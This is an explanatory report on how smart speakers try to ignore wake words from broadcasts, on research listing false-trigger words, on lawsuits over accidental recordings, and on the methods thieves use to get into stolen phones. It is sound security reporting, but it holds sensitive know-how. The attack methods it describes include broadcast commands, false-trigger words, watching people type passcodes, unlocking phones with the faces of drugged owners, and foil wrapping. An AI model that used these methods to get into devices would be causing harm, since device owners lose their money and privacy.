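The software divides the sound into short, overlapping stretches of time and into overlapping bands of frequency. It then measures the energy in each band during each stretch, on a logarithmic scale, which gives a grid of numbers. Let *E*(*n*, *m*) be the energy in band *m* during stretch *n*. The software takes the numbers in blocks of two by two and reduces each block to a single bit. In the 2002 algorithm by Haitsma and Kalker, on which Amazon based its own, the bit is 1 if

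[*E*(*n*, *m*) − *E*(*n*, *m* + 1)] − [*E*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *E*(*n* − 1, *m* + 1)] > 0

and 0 otherwise. It records whether the difference between two neighbouring bands has grown or shrunk since the previous stretch. Turning up the television adds the same amount to all four numbers, so the changes cancel out and the bit stays the same. All the bits together form the fingerprint.

The software compares two fingerprints by their bit error rate, which is the share of bits that differ. Fingerprints of two separate utterances of "Alexa" differ in about half their bits, as two random strings would. Fingerprints of two copies of the same recording differ in far fewer, even when one copy has been played on a television in a living room and picked up by a microphone.

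Noise flips some of the bits, so a noisy copy needs a longer fingerprint. Suppose the software declares a match when no more than 35 per cent of the bits differ, and the bits are independent. Two unrelated sounds would match by chance about once in 570 comparisons with 100-bit fingerprints, but only about once in a billion with 400-bit ones. Real bits are not independent, because the stretches and bands overlap, so a real system would need more bits. Longer fingerprints still make chance matches rarer, which is why Amazon builds up a fingerprint piece by piece as sound arrives and keeps comparing it as it grows.

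Amazon applies these comparisons in three places. Most Echo speakers have limited processors, so they hold only a small set of fingerprints of commercials that Amazon expects to be on air. A match with one of these stops the speaker from waking. Amazon's servers hold a much larger collection and can also use the sound that follows the wake word. By the time the servers find a match, the speaker has already woken, but it soon turns itself off.

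The third comparison deals with broadcasts that Amazon doesn't know about in advance. The servers compare each request with a fraction of the others that arrive at about the same time. If it matches requests from at least two other customers, the servers treat it as a broadcast and ignore it. They also keep the new fingerprint for a while, in case the clip plays again. In January 2019, the talk-show host Stephen Colbert said on television, "Alexa, buy 20 bundles of Bounty paper towels, overnight shipping!" A reporter later played the clip to an Echo Dot for Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking during Amazon’s Super Bowl ad*, and the speaker woke briefly, then turned off.

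This third comparison should also catch a trick like Burger King's second version. A new intonation defeats a stored fingerprint, but every smart speaker that hears the same programme still sends the servers the same new sound. The comparison would work equally well against a command hidden in a broadcast song, because it depends only on the sounds matching.

It works less well for small audiences. Suppose that *k* speakers send in the same clip and that the servers compare each request with a fraction *p* of the others. The average number of matches for each request is then λ = *p*(*k* − 1), and the chance of finding at least two is approximately

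1 − (1 + λ)e^−λ

Amazon doesn't publish *p*. If it were 1 per cent, a clip that reached 1,000 speakers would almost always produce at least two matches, but one that reached 100 would do so about a quarter of the time. An attacker who played a recording in a single home would produce none. An online video that people watch at different times would also be harder to match than a live broadcast, at least until the servers have stored the video's fingerprint.

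Amazon has acknowledged that the method is imperfect. In February 2018, it said that as many as 80 to 90 per cent of devices would not respond to an unexpected broadcast, according to Quartz. If such a broadcast would otherwise have set off a million speakers, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond. Amazon didn't say how it had measured the figure. A broadcast can reach many speakers. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey in which half of American households with internet access owned a smart speaker or smart display.

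### Marks in the sound and the direction of the voice

A broadcaster can also add a watermark to its soundtrack, a pattern that people can't hear but software can detect. Fortune (2018) described an Amazon patent that covers both approaches, sending snippets of a commercial to speakers in advance and putting an inaudible signal in the commercial itself. The patent doesn't show that Amazon uses watermarks, and Amazon credited fingerprinting when it explained its Super Bowl commercials. Amazon did mention marked commercials in its statement to the British regulator, but the cat food order suggests that whatever mark it used could fail.

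A speaker that checks for watermarks doesn't need a stored copy of each commercial. But watermarks depend on the broadcaster's cooperation. Amazon has good reason to mark its own commercials, while an advertiser that wants to wake speakers will leave the watermark out.

Other checks look for signs that a sound comes from a television, whatever it is playing. One clue is position, because a television stays in one place while a person may walk around as they speak. Position can't be the only clue, since someone giving commands from a sofa also stays in one place. An Echo has several microphones, and sound reaches the nearest one first, so small differences in arrival time indicate where the sound came from. Amazon's researchers trained a system on 311 hours of recordings from volunteers to combine these differences with the frequencies typical of each kind of sound. VentureBeat reports that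 the system improved recognition of media sound by 8 to 37 per cent, depending on the type.

Apple and Google declined to tell Popular Science how they deal with broadcasts. Google apparently blocked the Whopper commercial, which suggests that it could recognise a recording by 2017, but it is unclear how much of the process was automatic.

In February 2026, Amazon advertised Alexa+ during the Super Bowl with a commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant plotting to kill him. Amazon's page about the commercial doesn't mention how the company kept viewers' speakers from waking. Amazon probably used fingerprints, since it had the soundtrack in advance and had used them for earlier Super Bowls, but it has not confirmed this.

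The well-documented broadcast incidents all date from 2014 to 2019. No case in 2025 or 2026 was as prominent as Burger King's. Better filtering may explain this, but interest may also have faded because a speaker responding to the television is no longer news.

### Counting accidental activations

A speaker can also wake when nobody has said its wake word. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens by twice playing 134 hours of television, from 12 popular series of different kinds, to smart speakers in the United States and Britain. The speakers used Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri or Microsoft's Cortana.

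The researchers filmed the speakers to see when their lights came on, monitored the data the speakers sent over the internet, and checked the recordings that the companies made available in users' accounts. Checking several signs is useful because a light shows that a speaker has woken, but not that it has sent any audio over the internet.

The researchers found up to 1.43 accidental activations for every 10,000 words spoken, or 0.95 per hour. At that hourly rate, three hours of television a day would set off a speaker about 20 times a week. Most activations were short, but for some speakers, one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a couple of sentences. In an earlier account of the project, based on 125 hours of television, the researchers reported between 1.5 and 19 activations per speaker for every 24 hours of playing time. They found no evidence that any speaker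 recorded constantly.

Many activations didn't recur when the researchers replayed the same scene. In the earlier account, fewer than one in ten happened consistently. A phrase that scores close to the detector's threshold may set off the assistant once and fail the next time because of a slight change in the room. Such a phrase annoys the owner but is of limited use to an attacker, who wants one that works every time.

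Unlike the news reports, these measurements cover a known number of hours, so they can give an activation rate. That rate applies to those speakers, their software at the time and scripted American and British television. A quiet home would probably have fewer activations, and a noisy one with similar voices and names might have more. The study measured only whether the speakers woke. For an unwanted command to follow, the words after the false wake word must also happen to form a request that the assistant can carry out.

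### "Election" and "a city"

*Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?* (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers by playing them television series, news and collections of recorded speech in English, German and Chinese, and found hundreds of accidental triggers.

| Wake word | Phrase that also woke the speaker |
|---|---|
| "Alexa" | "election", "unacceptable" |
| "OK Google" | "OK, cool" |
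| "Hey Siri" | "a city" |
| "Cortana" | "Montana" |

Waiting for triggers to turn up in broadcasts is slow, so the team also searched for them in a pronouncing dictionary, which spells each word as a sequence of speech sounds. The researchers compared each word with the wake word using Levenshtein distance, the number of sounds that have to be replaced, added or removed to turn one into the other. Turning "Alexa" into "election" takes three changes: a different first vowel, "sh" in place of "s", and an added "n".

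A plain count treats every step alike, but a detector may barely react to one change and reject a word because of another. The team therefore gave each kind of change *e* a weight *w*(*e*) and defined the distance between a word *a* and the wake word *b* as the smallest total over all the ways of turning one into the other:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = min Σ *w*(*e*)

They then had a computer voice speak the words with the smallest distances and noted which ones woke the speakers. In all, they published more than 1,000 verified triggers.

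The search shows that false triggers follow a pattern. *FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extended this work with a program that generated 965 words that falsely trigger eight popular English and Chinese smart speakers. The researchers also retrained wake-word detectors on these words, which made the detectors resist them without becoming worse at recognising the real wake word.

Dubois and colleagues played unaltered television soundtracks. Schönherr's team and *FakeWake* searched for inputs that cause errors and found words or word-like sounds that anyone can say. None of the three studies used adversarial noise or other signals calculated to exploit one model's parameters.

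An attacker could still use such a list of false triggers, because a commercial that says "a city" raises less suspicion than one that says "Hey Siri". But a false trigger can disguise only the wake word. The attacker still has to deliver the command that follows, and people in the room will understand it if it is in plain speech.

Many speakers check the wake word a second time on the maker's servers. If the servers reject it, the light goes out and the assistant does not respond, but the speaker has already sent a few seconds of recorded sound out of the home. The same happens with broadcasts that Amazon recognises only on its servers.

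All these measurements predate Alexa+, Siri AI and Gemini's arrival on smart speakers. A new language model can change what happens after a false activation, but not how often a separate wake-word detector makes mistakes. With Google's Continued Conversation on, a false activation that gets a spoken reply can keep the microphone active for several more seconds.

### Lawsuits over the recordings

Accidental recordings became a legal matter in 2019, when news reports revealed that workers at the companies' contractors had been listening to some of them. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings and judged that 153, around 15 per cent, came from accidental activations. A contractor had leaked the recordings, so they may not represent all those that Google collected. In the same month, a contractor told The Guardian that people checking Siri's accuracy regularly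 heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple suspended the checks, apologised and later restarted them only for users who agreed to take part.

Users sued Apple and Google, claiming that Siri and Google Assistant had recorded them without consent after false activations and that the companies had passed recordings to others. Two people in the Apple case said they had seen ads for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them aloud.

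| Company | Settlement | Agreement filed in court | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $95 million | 31 December 2024 | Denied wrongdoing |
| Google | $68 million | January 2026 | Denied wrongdoing |

Apple's settlement covered owners of Siri devices in the United States between September 2014 and the end of 2024. They could claim up to $20 each for at most five devices if they swore Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. After the agreement became public, Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or sold it to anyone, and that it had settled to avoid further litigation.

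There was little dispute that the assistants sometimes woke by mistake. Google itself called these errors "false accepts", a term the lawsuit borrowed. But the settlements don't establish how often the assistants recorded people by accident, because no court tested the claims at a trial. They are even weaker evidence for the claim about advertisements. People see many advertisements and talk about many products, so some will match by coincidence, and the two accounts don't show that a recording caused the match.

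In a similar case against Amazon in Seattle, a federal judge ruled in July 2025 that Alexa users across the United States could sue the company together.

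## Crime records: how thieves get into stolen phones

Laboratory and consumer tests show which copies of a face or finger a phone will accept, but only evidence from real thefts can show whether thieves use them. Police rarely record how a thief opened a phone.

### How many phones thieves take

England and Wales have no national police count of stolen phones. The Office for National Statistics reports 115,891 thefts from the person in the year to June 2026, a fifth fewer than a year earlier, and 57,193 robberies of personal property. But the published police data don't show which of these thefts involved a phone, according to a Home Office minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2026).

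The national estimates come instead from a household survey, which also counts unreported thefts. Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2025) gives the survey's estimate as 235,000 victims in the year to March 2024. The price comparison site Uswitch (2026) gives the official figure for the following year as 272,000 thefts. The survey leaves out tourists and children under 16, so it probably misses many thefts in central London.

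The Metropolitan Police's figures for phones stolen in London, published in *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), combine thefts with robberies, in which the thief uses or threatens force.

| Place and period | Phone thefts and robberies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 272,000 | Household survey |
| London, 2024 | 81,439 | Police records |
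| London, 2025 | 71,867 | Police records |
| London, January to August 2026 | 39,793 | Police records |
| Brazil, 2025 | 830,890 | Police records |

The Brazilian total comes from a public security yearbook, reported in JC's *Mais de 830 mil celulares foram subtraídos em 2025, aponta relatório* (2026). The yearbook's separate counts of thefts and robberies add up to only 792,284, which is the total in Exame's *As 10 cidades com mais roubos e furtos de celular no Brasil* (2026). Neither article explains the difference.

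Public reports of phone theft usually leave out how the thieves got past the lock, as in a case from Vilnius. On the morning of 21 June 2026, somebody stole an iPhone 17 Pro on one of the city's main streets. The criminals then emptied the owner's bank account and took out a loan, according to Lrytas' *Pavogę vilniečio „iPhone“, nusikaltėliai išvalė ir vyro sąskaitą bei spėjo pasiimti kreditą* (2026). The police gave the phone's value, 1,349 euros, but there is no public account of how anyone got past its lock.

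Police seldom get the chance to learn how thieves get into stolen phones. In 2025, London's force identified and dealt with a suspect in 0.9 per cent of thefts from the person and 6.9 per cent of personal robberies, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. Of the 587,498 phones stolen in London between 2017 and February 2024, only 13,998, or about 2 per cent, were recovered. Knowledge of thieves' methods therefore comes from a few prosecutions, police statements, interviews with thieves and accounts by victims.

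Many thieves sell the phone, so they don't need to get into it. The National's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026) describes a gang that trafficked up to 40,000 phones from Britain to China. Street thieves received about $400 for each phone, and some phones resold for as much as $5,000.

### Taking a phone that is already open

A thief who snatches a phone while its owner is using it gets it already unlocked, and then only has to keep the screen awake. Commander Andy Featherstone, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on phone theft, told The National that victims would be walking down the street on the phone when a thief pulled it out of their hand.

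In a July 2025 parliamentary debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Phone Theft*, an MP described a television documentary that featured a gang leader. According to the MP, the gang liked to take phones that were already unlocked and could empty a bank account within the hour. This account is third-hand and the gang leader may have been boasting, but it agrees with what Featherstone says about snatching.

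Phone snatching may be less common than publicity suggests. Neighbourhood Watch's *Mobile phone theft* reports a survey in which 14 per cent of the stolen phones had been grabbed from the owner's hand and another 14 per cent from a pocket or bag. But many of the thefts were more than five years old, so the survey may understate the recent wave of thefts by riders on electric bikes.

### Watching the passcode

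The same gang leader also spoke of watching people type their passcodes. The best-known evidence for this method comes from a February 2023 investigation by Joanna Stern and Nicole Nguyen of the Wall Street Journal. They described thieves in American bars who watched customers type their passcodes, then stole their phones. On an iPhone at that time, the passcode was enough to change the password of the owner's Apple account. Changing it locked the owner out and let the thief turn off the tracking that might have located the phone.

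In December 2023, the newspaper published an interview with Aaron Johnson, a member of a theft ring in Minneapolis, who was serving a 94-month sentence after pleading guilty to racketeering. Police estimated that the ring stole nearly $300,000, and Johnson thought the true figure was higher. He often got the passcode by striking up a conversation and asking for it. Once he had the phone, he enrolled his own face in Face ID, which gave him access to saved passwords and to apps locked with Face ID.

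The passcode let Johnson enrol his own face on the phone, which then correctly matched his face to the stored template. Even a system with perfect liveness detection and no false accepts would have let him in.

His case also suggests a drawback to avoiding biometrics and relying on a passcode. An owner who unlocks the phone with a face or finger types the passcode less often in public, so thieves have fewer chances to see it. For someone who spends evenings in crowded bars, turning off Face ID could make this kind of theft easier.

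### Tricking the owner

A thief with a locked phone can also try to get the passcode or account password from its owner. When somebody stole Veronica de Souza's iPhone in New York in March 2024, she marked it as lost and erased it remotely. The phone remained tied to her Apple account, so nobody else could set it up. In *Things the guys who stole my phone have texted me*, de Souza (2024) recounts the messages she then received, in which the senders tried to persuade, trick or frighten her into releasing the phone.

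There was nothing left on de Souza's phone to steal, so the senders presumably wanted a handset they could resell. Other thieves want the contents. In October 2026, the Metropolitan Police said early data showed more criminals posing as trusted organisations to obtain passwords and account details. The force attributed the change to better phone security, but gave no numbers.

### Force and threats

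The police added that some criminals threaten owners to make them hand over this information. A robber can also do so during the theft itself. The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts* reports that in 2025 London had 61,292 thefts from the person in which a phone was taken, and 10,207 robberies. In a robbery the thief used or threatened force to take the phone, but the figure doesn't show how many victims had to unlock it.

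In Brazil, forced transfers are common enough that insurers sell cover against them. JC describes policies named after Pix, the country's instant payment system, and some pay out when a robber or kidnapper forces the victim to send money. The victim opens the bank app with their own passcode, face or finger, so neither the phone nor the bank receives a false input.

### The face of a drugged or sleeping owner

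Between March 2021 and June 2022, a group of men drugged and robbed people they met outside Manhattan bars. Two victims, 25-year-old social worker Julio Ramirez and 33-year-old political consultant John Umberger, died. A jury convicted three of the men of murder, robbery and conspiracy. In May 2025, a judge sentenced two of them to 40 years to life and the third to 20 years to life, according to Gay City News' *Three sentenced for robbing and killing gay men in nightlife scheme*.

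Prosecutors said the men waited until a victim was incapacitated and then used the phone's face recognition to reach his bank accounts, according to Metro Weekly. Riley (2025) repeats this in a report on the sentencing. NBC 6 covers a wider series of robberies with at least 16 victims, and says only that in several cases the survivors and families "believe" the robbers unlocked the phones this way. Victims who were unconscious can't remember how their phones were unlocked, and a jury can convict someone of robbery or murder without deciding how he opened a phone. Face unlocking is a plausible explanation, but there is little published evidence of it for any individual victim.

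If the prosecutors are right, the robbers used the owners' real faces rather than a spoof (a copy), and liveness detection would not have helped because the owners were alive.

Face ID's attention check should stop a thief from unlocking a phone with the face of an owner whose eyes are closed, unless the owner has turned the check off or the thief uses a trick such as Tencent's taped glasses. The check offers less protection if the owner is drugged but awake. The reports from New York don't include the victims' phone models or settings, so it is unclear whether attention checks failed or were absent.

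A thief may also try to open the owner's eyes. In 2021, according to Chinese news reports, a court in Nanning jailed a man who had stolen money from his ex-girlfriend while she slept. He had pressed her finger against her phone to unlock it and lifted her eyelids to pass a face check in a payment app. The fingerprint sensor posed no such obstacle, because a person's finger looks and feels the same asleep or awake.

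### No confirmed theft with a copy

There is no publicly known, confirmed case of a thief opening a stolen phone with a copy of the owner's face or finger. The closest documented case is from 2016, when police in Michigan asked Anil Jain's biometrics group at Michigan State University to help them open a murder victim's Samsung Galaxy S6. The police already had the man's fingerprints from an earlier arrest. The researchers' first copies failed, but one printed from a digitally enhanced image of a fingerprint unlocked the phone.

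The case shows that a copied fingerprint can open a real phone without its owner's help. But the researchers had clear prints from police files, expert knowledge and several weeks, and a phone thief would usually have none of these. Android's 72-hour limit on biometric unlocking would now be an obstacle to an attack that takes weeks, even for a thief who had the prints and expertise.

The lack of a confirmed theft using a copy is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose thieves used copies in 100 of London's phone thefts in 2025, and police solved these at the usual rate of 0.9 per cent. The chance that police solved none of them would be about 40 per cent (0.991^100). Even if they solved one, the method would become known only if somebody asked about it and published the answer.

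Such a theft could also go unnoticed for other reasons. A working copy of the owner's face or finger produces the same result on the phone as the real one. The victim, who wasn't there, may assume that the thief guessed the passcode. If a partner unlocks the phone with a photograph, reads the messages and puts it back, there is no theft to report.

The lack of reported cases is better evidence against widespread use. If thieves had used copies in 1 per cent of London's 61,292 thefts from the person, there would have been about 613 cases, and police would have solved five or six of them on average. Over several years and many cities, at least one solved case would probably have reached the news. Thieves also have little reason to make copies when they can snatch an unlocked phone, watch the owner enter the passcode or sell the handset. This is what we would expect if, as Gilmer and colleagues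 argue, attackers choose the easiest way in.

If any thieves fool a phone's biometric lock, they most likely use a printed photograph, because it takes little effort. Which? and the Consumentenbond have shown that a photograph unlocks many Android phones, but they tested the phones in a laboratory and have not linked the weakness to any theft.

### What an opened phone gives a thief

Banking apps usually have their own lock, so a thief who has unlocked the phone still has to get past it. But the phone also receives password reset emails and the codes that many services send by text message. The thief can use these to set a new password and then lock the owner out of the account.

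Speight points to less obvious sources of information, such as any pictures of identity documents in the photo gallery and the Google Wallet history, which shows where the owner shops and the last four digits of their bank cards. A fraudster could use these details to answer security questions or sound convincing on the phone. According to JC, Brazilian criminals use stolen phones to make transfers, take out loans, take over social media accounts and defraud the owner's contacts.

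Thieves do not always need to unlock the phone. They can move the SIM card to another phone and receive the bank's text messages there, which even a perfect face or fingerprint lock would not prevent. Speight recommends a SIM PIN, which must be entered before the card will work in another phone.

### Defences against a thief who knows the passcode

Apple announced Stolen Device Protection in December 2023, ten months after the Wall Street Journal's investigation, and released it in January 2024. It is active when the phone is away from familiar places such as home and work, or everywhere if the owner prefers. While it is active, the user must pass Face ID or Touch ID to see saved passwords, and the passcode no longer works as a substitute. To change the Apple account password or the passcode, or to enrol a new face, the user must pass the same biometric check, wait an hour and pass it again.

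These rules block the steps that Johnson described. The delay also gives the owner time to act. In the Neighbourhood Watch survey, 55 per cent of victims took steps to protect their phone and data within half an hour, and another 22 per cent within two hours, so an hour's delay would have been long enough for between 55 and 77 per cent of them.

At first, owners had to turn the feature on themselves. By June 2026, Apple had turned it on by default, according to Shortlist's *Apple and London's Metropolitan Police have a new plan*. The change matters because people who have never heard of passcode theft are unlikely to look for a setting that prevents it.

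Google responded first to snatching. Theft Detection Lock, released in 2024, uses a machine-learning model to detect the motion of someone grabbing the phone and running, cycling or driving away, then locks the screen. Like any classifier, it will miss some thefts and sometimes lock the phone when its owner suddenly starts running. It also doesn't help if a thief quietly takes a phone from a table.

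London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, explains in *Phone thieves are losing their grip on London* that an Android owner can also lock a stolen phone from any other device with just its phone number and a quick verification step. Thieves can prevent this by wrapping the phone in foil, which blocks the signals that carry a tracking request or a lock command. In September 2026, London police chased a suspect into a pond and recovered six phones wrapped in foil. Google's Offline Device Lock counters this by locking the screen of a phone that loses its connection.

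Identity Check, which Google introduced in January 2025 on Pixel and Samsung phones, is the closest equivalent to Apple's feature. It requires a face or fingerprint scan to change the screen lock or other sensitive settings when the phone is outside places the owner has marked as trusted. In January 2026, Google extended Identity Check to every app that uses Android's standard biometric prompt, including banking apps. Google also announced that Theft Detection Lock would be on by default for new Android phones in Brazil.

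### More weight on the sensor

Stolen Device Protection and Identity Check make the phone safer against a thief who knows the passcode, because the passcode alone no longer opens everything. They also make a spoof more valuable, because a thief who has the passcode, as Johnson did, would now also need a copy of the owner's face or the owner in person to open what they protect.

The attempt limit may do little to stop a thief who knows the passcode. After five failed matches, an iPhone asks for the passcode, and the thief can enter it to re-enable Face ID or Touch ID. Android's overall limit for its most secure class allows a sensor to accept a copy in up to 7 per cent of tries. At that rate, ten independent tries would give the thief about an even chance of success. The thief might also exploit Face ID's template updates, which follow a near match and a correct passcode. No crime report describes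 either method, but the limits on spoof acceptance were set when a thief with the passcode did not need a spoof.

The one-hour delay helps against both a thief with a good copy and a robber who forces the owner to look at the phone, because each has to wait before changing the account password. The robber would have to hold the victim for an hour or bring them back. But the delay doesn't apply to saved passwords, which either attacker can see after one successful match.

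### Whether losses have fallen

In June 2026, the head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, told LBC that about 80 per cent of phones stolen in London used to be reactivated abroad, and that the share had fallen to 20 per cent or less after Apple's security updates. The force has not published the data behind these figures. Even if they are correct, part of the drop could be due to timing. A phone stolen in May may still be in a shipping container in June, so recent thefts will show fewer reactivations than older ones until the phones have had as long to resurface.

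The number of thefts is harder to link to these features. The Independent's figures for thefts and robberies add up to about 67,100 stolen phones in London in 2023 and 81,400 in 2024, a rise of about a fifth in the year Apple released Stolen Device Protection. Perhaps few owners turned it on. Thefts then fell by about 12 per cent in 2025, before Apple turned the feature on by default. They fell by another 19 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, but the police were also using drones and fast electric bikes to catch thieves then.

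Android's features can explain little of the change in London, because four out of five phones stolen there are iPhones, according to Khan. In Brazil, phone robberies fell by 18.6 per cent in 2025, but robberies of pedestrians fell more, by 23.4 per cent, according to Exame's *Golpes avançam e roubos recuam* (2026). Whatever reduced phone robbery there seems to have reduced street robbery in general.

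None of these figures measures money taken from victims' accounts, which is what Stolen Device Protection and Identity Check were designed to prevent. In England and Wales, bank and credit account fraud rose by 13 per cent in the year to June 2026, to an estimated 2.8 million incidents. That total includes cloned cards, stolen account details and other fraud, so losses from stolen phones could have fallen even as the total rose. To show whether they did, banks would have to record which frauds began with a stolen phone and how the thief got into it.
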